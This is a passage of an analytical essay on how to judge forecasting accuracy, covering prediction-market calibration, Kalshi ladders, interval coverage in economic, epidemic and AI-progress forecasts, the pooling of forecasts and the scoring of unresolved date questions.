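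*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 914 binary questions from five platforms, all published from June 2023 onwards. The platforms' crowds had an average Brier score of 0.149. Only 38 of the questions came from Good Judgment Open, and about two thirds came from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, so the average is a poor guide to Good Judgment's accuracy. Where the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, it scored 0.240. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score between 0.21 and 0.25 on such questions, so the higher score doesn't indicate poor forecasting.

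The newest figures for a whole platform come from *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis covering 188,509 binary markets on Polymarket, with prices from November 2022 to December 2025. The prices' Brier skill score, which is normally measured against the base rate, was about 40% overall, with 57% for politics and 26% for sports. Sports results may be harder to predict, so the gap doesn't show that sports bettors are less skilled.

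### Accuracy and time to resolution

Forecasts ought to improve as the outcome gets closer. The Community Prediction's scores from 2023, measured at set times before each question resolved, mostly fit that expectation:

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
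| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | none | |

Each row covers a different set of questions, though. Only questions that ran for at least a year can have a one-year score, which leaves 334 of the original 1,710. The three-year score is better than the one-year score, and the five-year score is based on only eight questions, too few to show much. In a separate set of 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions, the correlation between a question's total length and its Brier score was 0.01.

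PredictionBook, an older hobbyist site, has more long-range data. Up to about 2021, 1,846 users made 47,548 predictions there on 14,033 questions.

| Time to resolution | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

Users' forecasts scored better five years ahead than five months ahead, probably because the long-range questions were easier. Users gave more low probabilities on those questions, and most of the events didn't happen. If every stated probability had been perfectly calibrated, the expected score would have improved from 0.138 at the shortest horizon to 0.118 at the longest. But calibration seemed to get worse in one respect, as users overestimated how often events would happen, and did so more at longer horizons. The Metaculus crowd had the same bias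 on a set of 798 questions, but its Brier score got worse at longer horizons, from 0.151 within a year to between 0.167 and 0.169 further out.

Pooling scores across questions can reverse the true trend. For example, a crowd might score 0.10 on a year-long question a year before it resolves and 0.05 a month before. If a second question opens a month before it resolves and the crowd scores 0.20 on it, the pooled score is 0.10 at one year and 0.125 at one month. Accuracy appears to get worse as the outcome approaches, although the crowd improved on the only question it answered at both times.

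The choice of questions can distort how accuracy appears to change with time horizon. If question writers save the hardest subjects for long horizons, pooled data will exaggerate how quickly accuracy declines. The data will hide the decline if writers mostly ask about unlikely events at long horizons, as PredictionBook's users seem to have done.

Deadline questions create a further bias because those that resolve early almost always resolve Yes. Halawi and colleagues give the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes on April 20, so it has no score for one week before resolution. It would have had one if the rocket had stayed on the ground until the deadline. Samples of forecasts made long before resolution therefore contain too many Nos, which makes them easier to forecast. On Metaculus, longer-lived questions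 tended to resolve Yes slightly less often (correlation −0.13).

To avoid this, Halawi and colleagues chose five forecast dates for each question based on its opening and official closing dates, and dropped any that fell after the question resolved. The crowd scored 0.162 on the first three dates and 0.149 on all dates. That is a modest improvement, but the questions were open for only about 70 days on average.

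Scoring forecasts close to resolution also makes a crowd look more accurate. On Metaculus questions that had resolved by March 2023, the crowd scored 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 averaged over the questions' lifetimes (lower is better). Averaging over every trade or update has the same effect if most of the activity comes in the last few days, when the answer may be nearly public.

The clearest evidence comes from following the same questions over time. Bürgi and colleagues did this for Kalshi contracts that had a price every day from ten days before closing. The average gap between price and outcome shrank each day, with a steep drop on the last day.

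### How market calibration changes over time

Le's study of 353 million trades measured calibration with the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the market price, P is the probability that fits the actual outcomes, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). If a is close to zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

Averaged across subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before closing. Political prices were the worst calibrated. About a week before closing, their slope was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83% (ignoring a). Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise, so the differences between individual slopes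 are less certain than they look. But *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that the calibration of sports contracts changes systematically as expiry approaches, and *The Price is (Almost) Right* found that Polymarket prices were too close to 50% overall, especially at longer horizons.

One possible cause is that traders have to tie up their money. A contract that will almost certainly pay $1 a year from now may sell for 95 cents because buyers want a return for waiting. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen proposed this explanation in 2013 for similar errors on an earlier market, InTrade.

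Organisers can correct such errors if they have enough past outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the same kind of logistic adjustment improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions.

### From a ladder to a distribution

Kalshi's contracts on inflation and interest rates form ladders, which are sets of yes-or-no questions about the same outcome at successive thresholds. Suppose that in a ladder on a benchmark score, "above 50" trades at 90 cents, "above 60" at 65, "above 70" at 30 and "above 80" at 8.

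The first step is to check that the prices are monotone. A score above 80 is also above 70, so the probability can never rise as the threshold rises. Here 90, 65, 30 and 8 pass the check. The next step is to subtract each price from the one before it, which gives the probability of landing between the two thresholds:

| Score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 100 − 90 | 10% |
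| Above 50, up to 60 | 90 − 65 | 25% |
| Above 60, up to 70 | 65 − 30 | 35% |
| Above 70, up to 80 | 30 − 8 | 22% |
| Above 80 | 8 | 8% |

Adding these up from the lowest bin gives the cumulative distribution, which is 10% at 50, 35% at 60, 70% at 70 and 92% at 80. The median is therefore between 60 and 70, or about 64 if the probability is spread evenly within that bin. Calculating the mean requires a typical value for each bin. The midpoints work for the inner bins, but the outer two have no midpoint, so their values have to be chosen. Choosing 45 and 85 gives a mean of 64.3.

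A series of deadlines works the same way, provided forecasters adjust their probabilities enough from one deadline to the next. The last bin covers the possibilities that the event happens after the final deadline or never happens.

Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) apply the subtraction to real prices in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. In July 2025, a contract on the upper end of the US Federal Reserve's target range for interest rates being above 4% in December cost 40 cents, and one on it being above 4.25% cost 22 cents. Since the Fed moves in quarter-point steps, the difference implies an 18% chance that the upper end would be exactly 4.25%.

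Real ladders sometimes fail the monotonicity check, often because nobody has traded one of the contracts recently. Suppose "above 80" in the invented ladder still shows an old price of 33 cents, while "above 70" costs 30. The bin between them then has a probability of −3%. If both prices were still available, a trader could buy Yes on "above 70" for 30 cents and No on "above 80" for 67. At least one of the two must pay $1, so the trader would make at least 3 cents before fees.

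*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) repairs such a ladder by setting negative bins to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. In the example, this leaves a 32% chance of a score above 80. Diercks and colleagues start from the most likely bin and work outwards, so that old prices in the tails can't distort the middle. Their approach would presumably cut the 33% to 30%. If an up-to-date price would have been 8 cents, both answers are badly wrong. The check can show that two prices conflict, but not which one is out of date.

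### How accurate the ladders are

Kalshi's ladders have predicted economic data at least as well as the usual forecasts. Diercks and colleagues compared them with Bloomberg's consensus of economists on the day of each release since 2022. For annual headline inflation, the ladder's median missed by 0.063 percentage points on average and the consensus by 0.081, an only marginally significant difference. For unemployment and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the two did not differ significantly. The ladder's median for the Fed's interest rate was exactly right just before every meeting, while forecasts from interest rate futures missed by 0.01 points on average.

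The distributions were also fairly well calibrated. Those for core inflation and interest rates showed no clear departure from perfect calibration in a statistical test. The result was borderline for headline inflation and unemployment, because low values came up a little too often.

Results were more mixed in Angelini's study of monthly inflation. For headline inflation, the ladder's mean had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.169 points, compared with 0.274 for a six-month moving average. For core inflation, the ladder's mean did slightly worse than the moving average, with an error of 0.118 points against 0.111.

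Angelini also scored three thresholds separately, one hour before 77 releases of headline or core inflation. Adding the base-rate score shows how misleading the raw Brier scores can be:

| Monthly inflation | Happened | Base-rate score | Ladder's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3% | 50.6% | 0.250 | 0.175 | 30% |
| Above 0.4% | 26.0% | 0.192 | 0.140 | 27% |
| Above 0.5% | 14.3% | 0.123 | 0.045 | 63% |

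The ladder's score is clearly lower at 0.4% than at 0.3%, but its improvement over the base rate is slightly smaller at 0.4%. The 63% at the highest threshold is based on only 11 cases of inflation above 0.5%.

A ladder can still provide information that a single best guess leaves out. Headline inflation exceeded 0.4% in 13 releases. The ladder gave at least even odds to a figure above 0.4% before 10 of them, and it gave one false alarm. The median forecast in a Reuters poll of economists was above 0.4% before only 8 of the 13.

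### Mispricing at low probabilities

The outermost contracts in a ladder are the least reliable, partly because few people trade them. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that good average accuracy doesn't rule out large errors there. The best-known error is the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. Bürgi and colleagues found it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded up to April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

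A small error in the probability can produce a loss that large. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, the price is wrong by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40% before fees. Such errors have little effect on a Brier score, but they matter much more to someone who needs to know whether a disaster has a 5% or a 3% chance.

Bürgi and colleagues also fitted separate lines for different kinds of contract. One group contains overlapping contracts, including thresholds for the same quantity, such as "GDP growth above 2%" and "above 3%", and other types, such as which phrases the Fed chair will say. For this group, the fitted line implies that 5-cent contracts win about 3.3% of the time and 95-cent contracts about 96.6%. A distribution built from such prices would therefore put too much probability in both tails. Splitting a quantity into separate bins doesn't solve this problem, since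 a 5-cent bin wins about 3.4% of the time.

Angelini's data appear to show the opposite error. In the third of cases where the ladder gave the lowest probability of monthly inflation above 0.4%, that probability averaged 0.0%. But with probabilities taken a week before release, inflation exceeded 0.4% in 5 of these 25 cases, compared with 4 of 25 a day before and 2 of 26 an hour before. The lowest price on Kalshi is 1 cent, so a probability of zero probably comes from how the distribution was constructed. For instance, a ladder may have no contract at a high enough threshold, so traders may never have priced those outcomes.

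Even a recent price on a heavily traded contract may not equal traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders ignore risk and bet everything, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For a price of 10 cents, that range is 1% to 19%. Later work found that the price does equal the average belief if traders bet more cautiously, maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the bias on Kalshi.

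## Quantity questions: how often outcomes fall inside the stated range

When people state a range for a future number, the outcome tends to fall outside it more often than they intended. Economists and epidemic modellers have made this mistake across thousands of forecasts. The record for AI is shorter, and it is harder to interpret because many of the misses have the same cause.

### Checking a distribution against outcomes

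The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside a stated range. A 50% range runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, and an 80% range from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Over many questions, about 50% of outcomes should land inside the 50% ranges and about 80% inside the 80% ranges.

A percentile histogram shows whether the misses fell above or below the stated range, which coverage doesn't. To build one, an evaluator computes each outcome's percentile in the forecast's own distribution, 100 × F(o), and counts how many outcomes fall in each fifth of the scale. The FrontierMath result, for example, was at about the 11th percentile of the early forecast, assuming the lower half of the curve was bell-shaped. If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcomes spread evenly over the fifths.

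Here are four invented forecasters who each answered ten questions:

| Outcome's percentile | Calibrated | Overprecise | Too wide | Median too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–40 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40–60 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 60–80 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 80–100 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Inside the 50% range | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Inside the 80% range | 8 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Above the median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

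Overprecision puts too many outcomes at both ends of the histogram, while overly wide ranges put too many in the middle. The last forecaster's 50% ranges contained exactly five of the ten outcomes, so checking only those ranges would reveal no problem, but the histogram shows that outcomes tended to be higher than the forecaster expected.

Ten questions aren't many. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 5.5% chance of catching two or fewer outcomes in ten 50% ranges, but only a 0.6% chance of catching four or fewer in ten 80% ranges. The overprecise forecaster's 80% ranges are therefore much stronger evidence than the 50% ranges. (Both figures assume that the ten questions are independent, which they often aren't.)

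### Professional economists

Each quarter, economists in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters divide 100% probability among bins for inflation and output growth, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts from the survey since 1968, in which the economists were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two thirds of the time.

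The time horizon affects how often outcomes fall inside the stated range, which a single average hides. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an analysis from the New York Fed, compared the squared error of each forecast with the variance implied by the forecaster's own bins. The ratio of the two should average 1. For forecasts made between 1982 and 2022, it averaged between 2 and 4 at horizons of one to two years. A ratio of 4 means that the stated standard deviation was half as large as it should have been. Assuming bell curves, a 90% range would then contain the outcome only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for a ratio of 2.

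The ratio was below 1 at horizons under a year, so the economists' ranges were, if anything, too wide. People who adjust their ranges too little as the horizon changes would produce this pattern.

The evidence for overprecision is weaker than the ratios suggest. The margins of error for the inflation ratios included 1 at every horizon, and growth forecasts were clearly overprecise only at horizons beyond six quarters. The results also depend on the curve fitted to each economist's bins, and Liberty Street Economics reports that a more conventional curve gives quite different results at long horizons. Forecasts centred consistently too high or too low can also push the ratio above 1, because this bias adds to the squared errors.

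### Epidemic forecasts

The largest set of quantity forecasts comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts ran with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, teams from universities, companies and government submitted quantiles for future cases and deaths. Nearly all the forecasts came from computer models, so they can also show whether overprecision is only a weakness of human intuition.

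In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models that had made 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, between April 2020 and October 2021. The median model's 50% ranges contained 41% of outcomes, and its 95% ranges contained 79%. No model's 95% ranges contained as many as 95% of outcomes. The last column below compares each model's weighted interval score (an average of interval scores over several ranges, where lower is better) with that of a naive baseline, which used last week's figure as its median.

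| Model | Coverage of 50% range | Coverage of 95% range | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Naive baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.83 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

Models often had good coverage without good accuracy, or the reverse. Nearly half of the fourth model's 95% ranges missed the outcome, but it still beat the baseline by 25% because its central forecasts were good. The fifth model had respectable coverage but more than three times the baseline's error. The third model's ranges were too wide in the middle and slightly too narrow in the tails, so neither "overprecise" nor "underprecise" describes it properly.

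Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were much worse than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. No team's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes at national, state or county level. Only 7 of 22 models beat the naive baseline for states. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the state results. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, at the start of the Omicron wave, at every horizon the results for most locations fell outside the 95% range.

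The questions about cases and deaths were of the same kind, and many of the same teams forecast both. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so forecasters could use case reports to predict deaths but had no such early signal for cases. As with the AI survey questions, the subject mattered more than the question type.

### AI forecasts made before 2025

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus that became the AI Progress tournament. The tournament offered prize money and asked about benchmark scores, computing power, publication counts and economic indicators at horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. Most of those forecasts came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how well people forecast AI today.

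The scores below are for Metaculus's own aggregate in the tournament, taken when each question closed, and for forecasters in an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020. A flat curve over the question's range scores zero, and higher scores are better.

| Continuous questions | Average log score |
|---|---|
| AI Progress tournament (69 questions) | 0.701 |
| Earlier AI series, 2019–2020 (11 questions) | 1.766 |
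| All resolved continuous questions on Metaculus | 2.17 |

If these are natural logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability density on the outcome as a flat curve would, and those in the earlier series nearly six times as much. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat curve.

This comparison is weak evidence of a sharp drop in accuracy. The earlier series had only 11 resolved continuous questions, and its forecasters were a hand-picked mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so scoring forecasts at closing time is a harsher test in the tournament. The score also depends on how wide a range the question writer chose.

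The tournament's percentile histogram was roughly flat when all the questions were pooled, but not when they were split by subject. Benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and publication counts were lower. These errors cancelled out in the pooled figures, much as they did in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues.

When forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high. More outcomes landed below the 10% quantile than between it and the median, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have four times as many between the two as below the 10% quantile. There was little sign of last-minute bad luck, such as a breakthrough published the day before a question resolved.

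Forecasters made the same mixture of errors in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. For three AI benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems achieved. Experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If those are the chances of scoring at least that high, two of the three scores were outside the superforecasters' 80% ranges, and all three were inside the experts'.

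Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. So the forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology.

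### AI forecasts since 2025

The current record begins with the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. Besides FrontierMath, it covered four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |

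Three of these results beat the forecast and one fell short, mostly by modest amounts. The big miss was on revenue. One participant's review on the blog Planned Obsolescence reports a slightly different pattern, with forecasts somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Medians can show whether forecasts were generally too high or too low, but not whether the stated ranges were too narrow, because a median is a single number.

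Forecasts for 2026 did much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most panellists forecast even lower scores than Todd on both tests.

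Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's median for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion, which may turn out too high.

In October, the results for three of Todd's five formal forecasts were inside the stated interval, and the other two forecasts were well below the results. This record is hard to interpret because, if these were 80% intervals, three or fewer of a calibrated forecaster's five results would fall inside them about a quarter of the time. Two of the three hits were also forecasts for the end of 2026, so they could still become misses. One was for revenue, and the other was for the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability, which Todd expected to be about six hours.

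The evidence that almost everyone underestimated AI is good for revenue and for benchmarks in 2026. It is weaker for benchmarks in 2025, since the survey's median forecaster was about right on two and too high on another. Some forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Even so, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic had around $65 billion.

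A proper test of stated ranges for AI would need many forecasters, many questions and a fixed level of confidence. None of the evidence above meets that standard, but one such test is under way. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030 by readers of Carlini's website. Many of the questions asked for a 90% range. Carlini suspects the readers are overconfident, but it was too early to grade their forecasts.

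### Many misses with one cause

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for ten AI benchmarks in one year, and all ten results are above their ranges. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss all ten about once in ten million attempts. If one common factor completely determined all ten scores, a calibrated forecaster would miss all ten in about one year out of five and none in the other years, so ten misses in a single year would be as likely as a miss on a single question.

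Real questions fall between these extremes. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n errors is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 independent errors. With a hundred questions it is 1.98, and no number of extra questions will bring it above 2.

Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores move closely with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. Todd's two misses are on benchmarks that rose in the same months for much the same reasons, so they are perhaps only slightly better evidence than one miss would be.

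Epidemic forecasts have this problem on a large scale. About 9.4 million of the 9.7 million case forecasts were for individual counties, and all of them came from 73 weeks with a few large waves. Teams mostly forecast too few cases while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. When Omicron arrived, cases rose above the forecast ranges in thousands of counties at once. Lopez and colleagues also found that the ensemble's accuracy was similar in neighbouring states. The evidence of overprecision is convincing because it comes from several separate waves, but the relevant sample size is closer to the number of waves than to 9.7 million.

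Adding forecasters doesn't solve this either. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested 991 people on six questions, with different AI assistants to help them. Across all six questions, the two main assistants improved accuracy by similar amounts, between 24% and 28%. Without one unusual question, the gains were 41% for the assistant designed to give good advice and 29% for the one designed to give bad advice. Having so many people made the results for those six questions precise, but it couldn't show what would happen on six others.

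Misses from different periods and for different reasons help show that a bias is lasting. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and again on the LEAP panel, after the whole field had seen the earlier surprises. This repeated error is better evidence than a dozen extra benchmarks from 2026 would be.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

Anchoring is one proposed cause of ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster starts from a best guess, moves outwards to set the ends of the range, and stops too soon. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes overprecision as putting too much probability around a favoured answer, and notes that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Anchoring fits the economists' long-term forecasts but not their short-term ones, whose ranges were too wide.

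Anchors can also be out of date. The AI survey gave forecasters a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion.

The assumed growth rate was also too low. According to Epoch AI, many respondents extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year. Even from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, that gives a range of $12.8 to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. A range for a growing quantity has to include uncertainty about the growth rate, and that uncertainty compounds. Doubling or tripling each year for two years gives 4 to 9 times the starting value.

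Todd names two errors of this kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The midpoint is a reasonable centre, but a narrow range around it can exclude both of the outcomes the forecaster thought most likely. The other error was to think of progress in percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly without any change in the trend.

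Still, trend extrapolation is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Cybench was the survey's worst benchmark miss, and Epoch AI found that some respondents had ignored the existing trend because they expected the test to be hard. The problem seems to be more with treating one trend as certain than with using trends at all.

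Changes in the measure are easier to overlook. LiveCodeBench Pro replaces its problems over time, so a score depends on which set the AI was given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the problems from one quarter of 2025, while Todd gives 53% for the end of the year. Both figures are far above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026, and the lower one matches the median expert's forecast for 2030. But whether a forecast of 40% was too high or too low would depend on the problem set. Similarly, the RE-Bench result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

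During the pandemic, the definition of a reported case changed over time and differed between states, and many infections were never counted because people tested at home. Lopez and colleagues found that leaving out the weeks with revised or anomalous data made little difference to their results. Data errors therefore can't be the main reason the forecast ranges were too narrow, although this check could have missed a gradual change in what counted as a case. The models' assumptions were probably a bigger problem. Only 3 of the 26 case models allowed for people changing their behaviour during the forecast period.

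### Combining several people's ranges

Organisers usually combine forecasts before publishing them, and the method they use affects the width of the combined forecast. One method averages the distributions. For each value, it averages the forecasters' probabilities of an outcome at or below that value. The other method takes the average or median of the forecasters' 10% quantiles, then does the same for the other quantiles.

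Suppose Ana forecasts a benchmark score with a bell curve centred on 40, and Ben with one centred on 60. Both have a standard deviation of 5.

| Forecast | 80% range | Chance of a score from 45 to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33.6 to 46.4 | 16% |
| Ben | 53.6 to 66.4 | 16% |
| Average of distributions | 35.8 to 64.2 | 16% |
| Average (or median) of quantiles | 43.6 to 56.4 | 68% |

Averaging the distributions gives a curve with two peaks and an 80% range more than twice as wide as Ana's or Ben's. Combining the quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 50, as narrow as each of theirs. This second curve puts 68% of the probability in a region that both of them considered unlikely.

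The widths follow from a formula in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. With equal weights, the variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 25 + 100 = 125, a standard deviation of 11.2. Averaging quantiles gives the same mean but never a larger variance. If the forecasts are bell curves, the resulting standard deviation is the average of the forecasters' standard deviations, here 5.

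With three or more forecasters, taking the median of quantiles can also leave someone's forecast out of the result. If Chloe joins with an equally narrow curve centred on 90, the median at every quantile is Ben's, so the combined forecast is identical to Ben's. Averaging the distributions would instead keep a third of the probability around 90, which helps if Chloe has noticed something the others missed but hurts if Chloe misread the question.

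The Forecast Hub took the median of quantiles for its case ensemble. Such an ensemble can have better coverage than its members without being wider, because combining forecasts makes the centre more accurate. Suppose two forecasters' standard deviations are half as large as they should be, so each one's 95% range contains the outcome 67% of the time. If their errors are independent, averaging their quantiles raises this to 83%, with a range of the same width. Averaging doesn't improve coverage if they make the same error, which is roughly what happened at the start of each wave, when most models' forecasts were too low.

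Disagreement between forecasters can reveal overprecision before anyone knows the outcome. If the score is 50, Ana and Ben each miss by 10 points, so their average squared error is 100. Any other score would make it larger. But their standard deviations of 5 imply an expected squared error of only 25. Forecasters who regularly disagree this much, with ranges this narrow, can't all be calibrated.

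For such a group, averaging the distributions is the safer choice. For forecasters who are already calibrated, it makes the result too wide, because it adds their disagreement to ranges that already allow for their errors. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* recommends choosing a method according to what the disagreement means. Averaging distributions treats it as real uncertainty about the world, while averaging quantiles treats it as something like sampling error. Ana and Ben's forecasts might differ because, for instance, only one of them expects a new model to come out before the deadline. The two peaks are then informative, and a forecast centred on 50 would be misleading.

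*Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of long-range COVID-19 projections, describes a compromise: a trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averages the rest. This gives narrower ranges than a full average of the distributions. But it needs at least three forecasters, and it can discard the probability from the one who was right about an unusual outcome.

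## Date questions: unresolved events and errors of timing

A date question can't be resolved until the event happens, so the questions resolved so far tend to be about events that happened early. If forecasts are scored only on those questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to predict dates that are too late.

### Why a perfect forecaster looks late

Suppose someone forecasts the dates of 100 unrelated events and gives each exactly the right distribution, an exponential with a mean of ten years. This distribution fits an event whose chance of happening in the next month stays the same until it happens. The cumulative distribution is F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), with t in years, so the 25% quantile is 2.9 years and the median is 6.9 years.

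The forecast gives each of the 100 events a 25.9% probability of happening within three years (F(3) = 0.259), so about 26 have happened by then. About 25 of those happened before the forecast's 25% quantile, because a quarter of all 100 events did. An evaluator who looks only at the 26 known dates therefore finds 96% of them below that quantile, instead of the expected 25%. These 26 events took 1.4 years on average, compared with a forecast mean of ten years.

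| Years since the forecasts | Events that have happened | Share of those before the 25% quantile | Share of those before the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 26 | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 63 | 40% | 79% |
| 30 | 95 | 26% | 53% |

The distortion takes decades to fade. Statisticians call the 74 dates still missing at year three right-censored, meaning they are known only to fall after year three.

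Date questions can stay open for decades. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, opened in March 2021 and is scheduled to resolve on January 2, 2100. Before then, it can resolve only if the event happens.

### Counting every question

The simplest remedy is to include all the questions, resolved or not, and compare the number of events that have happened with the number the forecasts implied. In the example, the forecasts implied 26 events by year three, and 26 happened. If the forecasts differ from question to question, the evaluator adds up the probabilities they gave for each event happening by now. Three questions at 10%, 40% and 70% imply 1.2 events.

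Chance alone would usually put the count for the 100 events between 17 and 35. A count of 45 would show that events were coming sooner than forecast, and a count of 10 that they were coming later. This assumes the events are unrelated, which AI milestones often aren't.

The evaluator can check quantiles in the same way. They take every question whose 25% quantile has passed, whether or not the event has happened, and check whether a quarter of the events happened by their 25% dates. At year three, all 100 questions qualify and 25 events happened in time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated at that quantile. The evaluator can't check the medians until year 6.9.

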